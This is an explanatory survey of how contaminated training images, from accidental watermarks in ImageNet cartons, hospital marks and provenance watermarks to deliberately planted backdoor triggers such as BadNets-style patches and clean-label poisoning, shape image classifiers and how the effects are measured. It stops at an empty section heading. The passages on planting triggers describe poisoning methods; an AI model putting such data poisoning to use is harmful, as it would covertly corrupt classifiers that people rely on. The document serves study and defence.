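# How contaminated training images shape image classifiers, and how the contamination is detected and removed

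## What contaminated training data is and how its effect is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog", "stop sign" or "carton". A training procedure derives its rules from a large set of labelled images. The rules can use anything in those images that helps to predict the labels, including patterns that have nothing to do with the classes. Such a pattern might be a watermark that happens to appear on many pictures of one class, or a small coloured square that an attacker has pasted onto some of the pictures. Training data that contain such patterns are contaminated.

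### How a classifier learns from labelled images

Most image classifiers are neural networks. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early demonstration of the coloured-square attack, gives the standard description. The network receives the image as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The outputs of a layer are its activations. The activations just before the output layer form the network's representation of the image, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers.

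The output layer turns the representation into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into predicted probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

Training sets the weights. It needs a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The usual choice is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 when the network gives the correct label 90% and about 4.6 when it gives it 1%. The procedure changes the weights in many small steps so as to reduce the total loss over the training set:

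minimise over θ: Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where θ stands for all the weights, xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its label and L for the loss. Nothing in this sum concerns the reasons for a correct answer. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, split it into one part for the clean images and one for the poisoned images, and the loss function is the same in both. If the attacker does not control the training, the procedure simply minimises the total.

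### Contaminants, shortcuts and backdoors

A contaminant is a pattern in some training images that has no real connection with the label. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that hold in the world from those that arise only from how the data was collected. Waterbirds do spend time near water, so a classifier that relies on the background is using a real correlation, though the wrong one if the task is to recognise the bird. But if a photographer's signature appears on the waterbird pictures in a collection and on none of the landbird pictures, the signature is a contaminant, because its correlation with the label exists only in that collection. The survey groups deliberate poisoning with such accidents.

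A classifier may or may not use a contaminant in its training data. If it does, it has learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under changed conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by their position, so it did no better than guessing on pictures that broke this arrangement.

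A backdoor is a planted shortcut that a classifier uses only when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger pushes predictions towards a chosen class, called the target class. According to Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, a successful backdoor must make the trained model respond to the trigger while leaving it about as accurate on clean images as a model without the backdoor. They also point out that some features act as triggers without being planted. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can push a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, towards "tennis ball". Adding antlers to other pictures makes a classifier trained on the small-image collection CIFAR-10 more likely to answer "deer". They see a planted trigger as one more feature of the data. This is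 the main reason for studying accidental contamination and attacks together.

Attackers can plant a trigger with or without false labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes and gives them the target class's label, so that a horse with a red square is labelled "dog". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto ImageNet cats without changing the labels, and the trained classifier became more likely to label other images "cat" when they contained a hat. Clean-label poisoning is harder to spot by inspecting the training set because the labels are correct. Accidental contamination usually resembles it, since an image with a stray watermark tends to show what its label says. However, in *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers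 on backdoor defences and found that the great majority tested only against dirty-label attacks.

### Who controls what

In an accident nobody controls anything. Someone gathers pictures from the web or from a few hospitals, and the pattern comes along with them.

An attacker with modest access can add images to a collection that somebody else will train on. Guo and colleagues imagine the attacker leaving poisoned images on the internet as bait. Whether the attacker also chooses the labels depends on who does the labelling. When the attacker can't control the labelling, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, regards clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker leaves the labels unchanged, as the realistic case. It adds that this kind of poisoning typically takes more poisoned images.

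An attacker has the most control when they run the whole training process. Gu and colleagues describe a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and so sends its design and the training set to an outside company, which returns the trained weights. The company can add images, change labels, alter the training settings or write the weights directly.

The attacker's position also limits what the defender can examine. Someone training on scraped images can search them for contamination, but a user who has only the finished weights must rely on the model's responses and possibly its internal activations. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed apply at this late stage, and researchers commonly assume that the defender has at least some images known to be clean.

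A backdoor attack requires control over training, and somebody must also place the trigger in an image when the classifier is in use. If the contaminant is accidental, such as a watermark common in one class's training images, the second step can happen without an attacker, whenever the classifier is given a watermarked picture of something else.

### Why test accuracy misses the problem

The usual check on a classifier is its accuracy on labelled images not used in training. NIST observes that poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in standard metrics such as this one. The check can miss a contaminant in two ways.

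The test images may lack the pattern, so the shortcut is never triggered during testing. In the outsourcing scenario of Gu and colleagues, the user accepts the model if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. A well-made backdoor barely changes that accuracy; their own backdoored street-sign classifier lost less than 1%. The pattern can also be missing from the test images by chance. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many of ImageNet's training images of cartons carry a watermark, but none of its validation images of cartons do.

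The test images may instead share the correlation, as normally happens when someone splits a single collection at random into training and test parts. The pattern then appears with the same class in both, so the shortcut produces correct answers and raises the score. Geirhos and colleagues argue that no test on data drawn like the training data can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because both give the right output. Their example is a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others.

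A classifier's score can depend heavily on the make-up of the test set, as the design of an experiment in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) illustrates. The researchers stamped symbols onto chest X-rays, one symbol for each of five findings. About 81% of the training images received the symbols that matched their labels, 9% received the wrong symbols and 10% received none. For each finding, the researchers made two test sets from the same X-rays, one with the symbol on images of patients who had the finding and the other with the symbol on images of those who did not. A model that relies on the symbols should score very high on the first set and very low on the second, so both scores are needed to describe it.

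### The same images with and without the pattern

To measure the effect of a suspected pattern, researchers run the classifier on a set of test images, add the pattern to each one without changing anything else, run the classifier again and compare the outputs. Because the object in each image stays the same, a systematic shift towards one class is hard to attribute to the object. The test requires only the ability to submit images and read the outputs, not access to the training data or the weights. Li and colleagues applied it to the ImageNet watermark, and reported both the probability each model assigned to "carton" before the watermark was added and how much that probability changed afterwards.

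The effect of a contaminant can also be measured by removing it from images. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) describes a trial on ImageNet pictures of horses and zebras in which removing a watermark changed the predicted class in 1.2% of all images. Few of the pictures had a watermark, and among those in which the method detected one, removing it changed the predicted class in 24.5%. When a contaminant is rare in the test set, the rate among images that contain it better describes the classifier.

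Outputs can be compared by label or by probability. Probabilities are better evidence where the classifier provides them, because labels can miss weak shortcuts. If a pattern raises the probability of the target class from 2% to 40% while another class stays at 55%, the label does not change, and a count of labels shows no effect. However, label counts are easier to compare across studies, and most of the literature relies on two of them.

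Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the contaminant that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is present. It is measured the same way when the contamination is accidental. Both measures are needed to judge a defence, because either is easy to satisfy alone. For example, a model that labels every image "dog" is useless, but its attack success rate is zero if the target class is "cat". Even so, Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the defences published at AI conferences reported the attack success rate and only 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the shares were about 80% and 39%.

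A third number, the contamination rate, is the share of training images that carry the contaminant. It is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of the full training set or of a single class. Guo and colleagues define a ratio for each, and the two can differ greatly. CIFAR-100, a common benchmark, has 100 classes with 500 training images each, so an attacker who marks 250 images of one class contaminates half of that class but only 0.5% of the full set. Most studies of defences use rates of 1% or 5% of the full set. A clean-label attack on CIFAR-100 cannot exceed 1%, because at that rate every image of the target class already carries the trigger.

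Suppose a test set holds 9,000 images from classes other than the target class. With the trigger added, the classifier assigns 8,100 of them to the target class, so the attack success rate is 8,100 / 9,000 = 90%. Without the trigger, it mistakenly assigns 45 of the same images to that class, a baseline of 45 / 9,000 = 0.5%. At most 45 of the 8,100 would have been assigned to the target class without the trigger, so the trigger changed the outcome for at least 8,055 images, or 89.5% of the 9,000.

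The 90% success rate has to be read against the baseline, the share of images assigned to the target class without the trigger. If the classifier had already assigned 6,000 of the images to that class before the trigger was added, the same 90% would describe a poor classifier with a moderate sensitivity to the pattern. Both rates also depend on which images are counted. Guo and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class, as does *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026), while the formula in Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, averages over the whole test set. Suppose the example also included 1,000 target-class images, and the classifier labeled 950 of them correctly without the trigger and all of them correctly with it. The success rate would rise only from 90% to 91%, but the baseline would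 rise from 0.5% to almost 10%, and nearly all the images counted in it would be correctly classified.

A low baseline on the same model still does not prove that contaminated training data caused the effect, because some patterns can sway any classifier. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patterns that cause consistent misclassification in models trained on unpoisoned data. The problem is worst when an attacker computes the trigger by optimisation. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), such triggers succeeded on 82% to 97% of images when 1% of the training set was poisoned, but they already succeeded on 41% to 76% with a classifier trained on clean data. In one of the four settings, poisoning raised the rate from 76% to 97%, so most of the 97% did not depend on the poisoning. For such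 triggers, the right comparison is a second model trained in the same way without the contaminant. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) includes this comparison in its definition, which requires that the trigger not change a cleanly trained model's predictions.

Another useful control tests the same model with a different pattern. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) measures the success rate of a wrong trigger, which should be 0%. This control also helps avoid mistaking the effect of a covered image for a backdoor, since anything pasted onto a photograph hides part of it, and a classifier may misclassify the image simply because the object is harder to see.

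All of these comparisons require the tester to know which pattern to add. There are too many possible patterns to try them all. On a 32-by-32-pixel image, a three-by-three patch of black and white pixels already allows 460,800 combinations of design and position, and in full colour the number of designs alone is about 10 to the power of 65. The training data alone cannot identify the pattern either. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) restates an earlier result that two causal accounts can fit the same training distribution but differ on which feature will continue to predict the label. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly conclude that, without assumptions about the images or the attack, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from any other feature. It therefore matters how a pattern gets into the learned weights, how anyone can find it without knowing what it looks like, and whether it can be removed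 once found.

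## Watermarks in ImageNet and other accidental contamination

Many of ImageNet's training images of cartons have a watermark, a line of Chinese characters across the middle. Li and colleagues report that the characters name a carton factory or a person to contact there, and they suspect that the watermark was already correlated with cartons on the web, where ImageNet's pictures come from.

ResNet-50, a 2015 network long used as a standard baseline, labels only 48% of the unmarked validation cartons correctly, compared with 76% of images across all 1,000 classes. This could mean that the network learned to look for the characters, or that cartons are hard to recognise because a plain cardboard box has few distinctive features. Heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced the prediction highlighted the characters, but these are also hard to interpret because the characters lie on top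 of the carton.

### The ImageNet-W test

Li and colleagues therefore made a second version of ImageNet's validation set, called ImageNet-W. They put the Chinese word for "shortcut" (捷径), repeated three times in semi-transparent white text, across the middle of every image and kept the original labels. Every image now exists with and without the text, which allows the paired comparison described earlier.

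The two main measures are the IN-W gap, which is a model's accuracy on ImageNet-W minus its accuracy on the ordinary validation set, and the carton gap, which is the rise in accuracy on carton images alone. Both are zero for a model that ignores the text. A model with the shortcut should gain accuracy on real cartons but lose accuracy overall, because it classifies other things as cartons.

ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, to 88%. Across the models tested, overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average and carton accuracy rose by 26.7. The largest rise in carton accuracy, 52 points, came from a ResNet-50 trained on copies of ImageNet pictures with the textures of paintings. Replacing the textures discourages the model from relying on them but leaves the outlines of the characters visible.

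| Model and training data | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Change on ImageNet-W (points) | Change on cartons (points) | Change in mean carton probability, all images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with painted textures | 60.1 | −17.3 | +52 | +4.91 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16), ImageNet | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14), OpenAI's web data | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
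| CLIP (ViT-H/14), LAION-2B | 77.9 | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |

The most surprising results come from CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. It can classify an image "zero-shot", by comparing it with the names of the classes, without any training on ImageNet. It therefore can't have learned the shortcut from ImageNet's cartons, yet its carton accuracy rose by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found similar watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images that comes in versions of 400 million and 2 billion images and that other groups have used to train CLIP models. Those cartons are a plausible explanation, but to confirm it, someone would have to train the same model without them.

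### How much of the fall is a shortcut

The text also hides part of each object, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. The probabilities help to separate this effect from the text's association with cartons. Before the text was added, ResNet-50 gave "carton" an average probability of 0.07% over the whole validation set, close to the 0.1% expected for one of 1,000 equally common classes. The text raised the average by 7.56 percentage points, to about 7.6%.

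Much of ResNet-50's 26.7-point loss of accuracy is probably ordinary damage from the overlay, with images going to wrong classes other than carton. If the whole loss came from images that the network now called cartons, those images would make up at least 26.7% of the set, and their average carton probability could be no higher than 7.63 / 26.7, or about 29%. With 1,000 classes, the top label can have a probability that low, but networks are usually more confident. The conclusion is firmer for CLIP. The version trained on OpenAI's data lost 4.4 points of accuracy while its average carton probability rose by 0.01 points, so practically none of the loss can come from images relabelled as cartons.

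Li and colleagues also repeated the test on ResNet-50 with other texts, which serve as controls. Twelve letters of the Latin alphabet lowered overall accuracy by 5.5 points and raised carton accuracy by only 4. Arabic text lowered overall accuracy by 7.8 points and also raised carton accuracy by 4. Most of those losses presumably occur because the text covers part of the image. Japanese text lowered overall accuracy by only 2.7 points but raised carton accuracy by 18. Korean text lowered overall accuracy by 12.3 points and raised carton accuracy by 34. None of these is a perfect control for the original text, whose dense strokes probably cover more of the image.

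The watermark's effect on cartons was much stronger for scripts that look like the marks in the training set, and almost absent for Latin and Arabic letters. The researchers conclude that the presence of a watermark matters and its content does not. This holds for the meaning of the text, since none of the test texts named a carton factory, but less well for its appearance.

The rise in carton accuracy is the better evidence of a shortcut, because hiding part of a carton should make it harder to recognise. But the sample is small. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so each carton image accounts for 2 percentage points of accuracy. ResNet-50's rise of 40 points is a net gain of 20 images. If no image changed in the other direction, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 28 to 54 points, so the effect is clear but its size is uncertain. CLIP's rise of 12 points is a net gain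 of six images, with an interval of about 6 to 24 points under the same assumption.

A replication on ImageNetV2, a later set of test photographs, had only ten carton images. With the watermark added, ResNet-50 classified seven more of them correctly. Two of the CLIP models classified no more correctly, although the probability they assigned to "carton" on those images rose by 4 and 9 percentage points. Small differences between models on the carton measure therefore mean little.

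### Other classes that respond to the characters

Li and colleagues tested only whether watermarks made classifiers more likely to predict "carton". Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, examined all 1,000 outputs of each of 20 networks trained on ImageNet. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, discarded two that already had Chinese watermarks, and added a random string of seven symbols at a random position in each of the remaining 998. They did this separately with common Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits.

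They then measured how well each output's score separated the marked images from the unmarked ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked image scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the score carries no information about the mark. An AUC of 1 means that every marked image scores higher than every unmarked one, and an AUC of 0 means that every marked image scores lower.

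Chinese characters produced much higher values than the other scripts, and did so in classes with no obvious link to text, such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits had the most effect on classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable clue. This contrast is the strongest part of the study. All four sets of images had strings of equal length and font size in random places, so a general reaction to covered pixels would not produce such a clear difference between one script and the rest, even allowing for the denser strokes of Chinese.

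Some outputs instead gave lower scores to images with Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues count both higher and lower scores as sensitivity. By that standard, nearly all the networks had sensitive outputs, and GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, had up to 285 sensitive outputs out of 1,000.

ImageNet does not necessarily have 285 contaminated classes, because all the outputs of a network draw on the same representation. If a few numbers in that representation respond strongly to Chinese characters, the output layer can pass the response on to many classes, including some whose training images never had a watermark. GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161 have several such numbers, which separate marked from unmarked images almost perfectly. The AUC also compares scores rather than final labels, so the score for "broom" can rise reliably on marked images and still stay far below the winning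 score. The study therefore shows that the characters affect far more of the network than the carton output, but it does not show how often a watermark causes a network to label a picture of something else "broom".

The shared representation can also carry the effects of a contaminant into classifiers whose developers never used the contaminated dataset. Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet, keep its weights fixed and train only a new output layer for their own classes. When Bykov and colleagues did this with DenseNet-161 and Caltech-256, a collection of 256 object classes, the new outputs also responded to Chinese characters.

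### Networks trained in 2026

Most of the models in these two studies are now old, but ImageNet remains a common training set, and new networks trained on it still acquire the shortcut. Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, trained small vision transformers from scratch. These networks divide an image into patches and learn how much weight each patch should give to the others. A standard vision transformer, ViT-S/16, reached 78.9% accuracy on the ordinary validation set. On ImageNet-W, its overall accuracy was 10.0 points lower, while its accuracy on cartons was 28.7 points higher. DeiT-S, a similar network that also learns from the outputs of a larger one, lost 8.25 points overall and also gained 28.7 on cartons.

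These figures are averages over three training runs, which the earlier study lacked. The carton gain of ViT-S/16 had a spread of 6.4 points across the runs. All the runs used the same 50 test cartons, so repeating the training did not enlarge the sample of images. The study also proposed a form of attention that suppresses irrelevant patches. This method reduced the carton gain to 27.0 points in the first network, a reduction well within the spread, and to 23.0 points in the second.

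The figures are close to those of the older transformers, whose carton gains were mostly between 26 and 34 points when ImageNet was the only training data. Several years of work on training methods have evidently not removed the effect. The 2026 networks are small, though, so their results provide little evidence about the largest current models. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adapted ImageNet-W for CLIP and two other widely used models, SigLIP and DINOv2, but used it to compare methods for erasing a pattern from a representation. It is still unknown how strongly today's largest multimodal models associate Chinese text with cartons.

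### Photographers' tags, hospital marks and ink

Watermarks had misled a classifier before anyone tested ImageNet's carton images. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, an older collection of labelled photographs, recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that the tag appears in about 20% of the images.

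An experiment in the same paper helps explain why such a tag can escape notice. The researchers trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, using a watermark that indicated "zebra", and varied the proportion of watermarked images. At the highest proportion, the network learned only the watermark. It labelled every marked image "zebra" and every unmarked one "horse", so its accuracy was 100% on a test set where all the zebras and none of the horses were watermarked, but 50% on a test set without watermarks.

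At a proportion of 25%, close to that of the horse tag, the watermark changed accuracy by only 3.6 points. But when image regions were ranked by their influence on the prediction, the watermark already had an average rank of about 2.3, which rose only to 1.5 as the proportion increased further. The network was using the watermark well before the effect on accuracy was clear, probably because it could still classify most unmarked images correctly from the animals alone.

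In medicine, the stray mark often comes from the clinic. Zech and colleagues reported the best-known example in 2018, a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital from details of the X-ray. Li and colleagues note that models that diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays became markedly worse when researchers removed similar cues, such as hospital tags. Bykov and colleagues cite work by Anders and colleagues (2022) on skin-cancer classifiers that respond to the pen marks doctors draw on the skin.

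These medical marks are harder to dismiss as noise than a factory's name, because they carry real information within the clinics that supplied the data. Doctors are more likely to draw around a lesion that looks suspicious, just as the hospital's identity was informative about pneumonia. But a classifier that relies on the ink reproduces the doctor's judgment instead of adding an independent assessment, and it may miss a melanoma that nobody has marked. A classifier that relies on hospital tags will apply the old hospitals' disease rates to a new hospital, where they may be wrong.

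### Marks on AI-generated media

A newer kind of accidental contamination affects classifiers trained to tell AI-generated pictures from photographs. The two classes in their training data nearly always come from different sources, so any difference between the sources can become a shortcut.

Differences in file format can contaminate a dataset by accident. In GenImage, a widely used dataset for detecting AI-generated images, the real images come from JPEG files, which lose some detail through compression, while the generated ones are PNG files, which do not. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fake or JPEG?* that detectors trained on GenImage learn from traces of compression and from image size. Removing both differences from the data made the detectors much more robust to JPEG compression and considerably changed their results on images from unfamiliar generators.

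The imbalance can mislead researchers even when a detector needs no training. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector that seemed to improve when the researchers heavily compressed all the test images. The real images had already been compressed, so another round initially affected them less than the generated ones. When the researchers corrected for the difference in format, the trend under compression changed, but the ranking of the detectors stayed the same.

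Provenance watermarks could create a more severe version of the same problem. Companies put these visible or invisible marks on the output of their AI models so that others can later identify it. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's invisible watermark for images, which a separate program adds after the picture is complete. Photographs normally have no such mark. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that, in a sample of images shared on the social network X, 36 of 200 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had a SynthID watermark, while none of the pictures that were not AI-generated had one. The first marked pictures in the sample date from 25 April 2026, when OpenAI was still introducing the watermark, so later collections may well contain a larger share. When such pictures are in a detector's training data, the watermark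 is a contaminant that correlates with the label "fake".

The clearest evidence that detectors learn such marks comes from speech. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) trained two detectors of synthetic speech with the same design and settings, but only one saw training fakes with an inaudible watermark called PerTh. They then moved the watermark around in the test recordings and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the decision threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine recordings. Random guessing gives 50%.

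| Test recordings | Equal error rate, trained on unmarked fakes | Equal error rate, trained on watermarked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark on fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| No watermark | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Watermark on genuine speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |

A developer whose test data came from the same source as the training data would see the results in the first row, where the detector looks nearly perfect. The other two rows show that it had learned mostly the watermark. At its normal threshold, it missed 80% of unmarked fakes and flagged 58% of genuine recordings as fake once they had the watermark, compared with 37% and 0.3% for the second detector. It was also about 9 points worse on two outside collections without watermarks. Two further detector designs gave the same pattern. Because the second detector serves as a control, the large differences must come from the training data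 and not from a general disturbance caused by the watermark.

Müller and Debus also tested a commercial detector. When they added the PerTh watermark to 100 genuine English recordings, the number flagged as fake rose from 4 to 13. The vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of speech with this watermark. WavMark, which the researchers had no reason to think was in the training data, produced no false alarms. The numbers are small, especially for two other watermarks that led to 7 and 10 false alarms, but the vendor's account makes the training data a convincing explanation for the PerTh result.

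The commercial detector still caught nearly every fake after the researchers removed the watermark or left it out. It had evidently also learned real signs of synthesis, so the shortcut harmed genuine speakers without helping forgers. Models trained on large, varied datasets may often rely only partly on such accidental shortcuts.

*RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) evaluated ten detectors of AI-generated video. The training set had 2,400 camera videos and 2,800 generated ones with their original watermarks. Erasing the visible watermarks from generated test videos lowered the share that the detectors caught by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Erasing an unmarked patch of equal size lowered it by at most 2 points, so damage from the editing explains only part of the fall. For videos from OpenAI's Sora 2, whose watermark is prominent, the fall was 11 to 14 points, compared with 3 to 6 for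 two other generators. When the Sora 2 watermark was pasted onto camera videos, nine of the ten detectors recognised fewer of them as authentic, with drops of up to 9.0 points.

One detector, D3, needs no training, so it can't have learned an association between watermarks and fakes from these videos. Yet it lost 6.6 points when the watermarks were removed and 7.5 when false ones were added, about as much as the trained detectors. The marks must affect D3's measurements in some other way, which may also explain part of the effect on the trained detectors. Unlike the speech experiment, the study has no second set of detectors trained on unmarked videos. Its best substitute is retraining with altered watermarks, which recovered 3 to 4 points on each test, suggesting that roughly half of the effect was learned.

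There still seems to be no training experiment on still images as clean as the one on speech. Existing studies examine how watermarks affect detectors at test time, when they tend to hide fakes. *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?*, as Müller and Debus summarise it, found that provenance watermarks overlap with the signals of forgery and cause detectors to miss more fakes. *Beyond Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for general multimodal models asked to judge faces made with Google's Gemini. An invisible watermark was associated with lower detection accuracy, and the models still caught every fake after both visible and invisible marks were removed. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the watermark altering the fine pixel structure in which the models find traces of generation.

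The same kind of mark can thus have opposite effects. It may make a fake harder to spot for a detector that has never learned to associate the mark with fakes, but far too easy to spot for one trained on marked fakes and unmarked photographs. A developer who tests only with marked fakes would see the second detector as an improvement.

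## How training turns a pattern into a decision rule

Each step of training depends mostly on the images the network still gets wrong. With the logarithmic loss described earlier, an image's contribution to a step is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong labels. An image whose correct label gets a probability of 50% contributes about fifty times as much as one whose correct label gets 99%. If a pattern lets the network fit many images early, those images stop contributing much before the network has learned much from their content.

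The pattern's effect depends on how many images carry it. If most images in a class do, the classifier can fit them using either the pattern or their actual content, and learning one reduces the need to learn the other. If only a handful do, the effect depends on how clearly the pattern stands out and how large the classifier's error on those images would be without it.

### A pattern that accompanies most of a class

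In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove how the competition between a true rule and a shortcut ends in a small artificial case. Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The true rule is an exclusive-or (XOR), so the label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label in most examples (the majority) and is its opposite in a small share λ (the exceptions). The remaining numbers are noise.

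The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces a negative result with zero, multiplies the result by a positive or negative output weight, and adds it to the output. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, here a fresh batch every time.

XOR is the harder rule because neither of the first two numbers carries any information about the label by itself. The network has to combine them, but it can use the third number directly. Photographs are similar in that no single pixel identifies a carton, while a watermark has nearly the same strokes wherever it appears.

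In a very short first phase of training, each neuron's weight on the third number takes the same sign as its output weight. A neuron with a positive output weight then tends to switch on when the third number is +1, which raises the output and is correct for the majority. In the next phase, the two weights reinforce each other and grow exponentially. The weights that encode XOR grow at a similar proportional rate but start smaller by a factor of roughly √d, or about 10 when d is 100. By the end of this phase, the network's answer on a typical example is the third number.

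Growth is slow for the rest of the run, which is most of it. The table shows why, for a case with 1% exceptions. It gives each group's total contribution to a training step, which is the group's share of the examples multiplied by the probability the network gives to the wrong label.

| Probability given to the label that the third number indicates | Contribution of the majority | Contribution of the exceptions | Exceptions' share of the total |
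|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.495 | 0.005 | 1% |
| 95% | 0.0495 | 0.0095 | 16% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.00099 | 0.00999 | 91% |

At the start, nearly all of the contribution comes from the majority examples, which fit both the shortcut and the true rule. By the time the network assigns 95% probability to the label that the third number indicates, the total has fallen from 0.5 to 0.059. The majority examples are still evidence for XOR, but they now have little effect on the weights because the network already classifies them correctly.

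XOR is also harder to learn because the inputs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) have the same label but change a neuron's weights in opposite directions. Their contributions largely cancel unless the neuron is on for only one of them. This becomes exponentially rare as the weight on the third number grows, because that number alone then determines whether the neuron is on.

The main result, Theorem 3.2, applies to a network trained for about as long as it would need to learn XOR if the third number were noise. With high probability, its accuracy after training is close to 100% on the majority and close to 0% on the exceptions, and both figures approach those limits as d increases. The network therefore does far worse on the exceptions than random guessing would, but its overall accuracy on data with the same correlation is still about 1 − λ.

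The theorem requires a nearly perfect correlation. The share of exceptions must be much smaller than 1/log d, so it must shrink towards zero as the number of inputs, d, grows. The third row of the table shows why. The majority strengthens the shortcut and the exceptions weaken it, and these effects balance when the network's confidence in the shortcut equals the shortcut's actual reliability, here 99%. The proof needs exceptions to be so rare that training ends before the effects balance.

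### When exceptions are more common

If the share of exceptions, λ, stays constant as d grows, training can reach the balance. The shortcut then stops growing, and the true rule, XOR, has time to catch up. For a single idealised neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive XOR's growth rate as 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). This is about 0.40 with 10% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. The neuron therefore learns XOR almost 30 times more slowly with 0.1% exceptions than with 10%.

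In the simulations with enough exceptions, the network learned XOR and eventually classified both groups correctly, but it kept the shortcut. Some neurons encoded XOR and others encoded the third number, with little overlap. A contaminated classifier that passes a test on exceptions may therefore still contain the shortcut. This finding is less certain than the theorem because it rests on simulations and a calculation for one neuron. The whole analysis covers only two-layer networks with one true rule and one shortcut.

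Every example in this model has a third number, but in real datasets many photographs of a contaminated class have no watermark. A network can't fit those photographs with the shortcut, so they keep influencing training until it has learned something about their content.

*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a pattern's strength matters as well as its simplicity. The paper analyzes a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch of an image. In each image, one patch shows the true feature, another shows a misleading one, and the rest are noise. Let α be the share of training images in which the misleading feature agrees with the label. The network comes to rely on the misleading feature if (2α − 1) times the cube of that feature's strength exceeds the cube of the true feature's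 strength.

In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of bird images, α is 0.95, so a background about 4% stronger than the bird would be enough. With α at 0.6, the background would have to be about 71% stronger. At 0.5, the contributions for and against the misleading feature cancel, and the network does not learn it. The cubes come from this network's non-linear function, so the percentages would differ in networks that use a different function.

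Neither analysis accounts for the fact that ordinary training uses the same images many times, which lets a network fit the exceptions by memorising them individually. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that this is especially harmful in combination with a shortcut. The network can use the shortcut to fit the majority of images and memorise the exceptions, so the training loss can fall to zero, leaving no training signal to push the network towards a general rule.

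### A pattern on a handful of images

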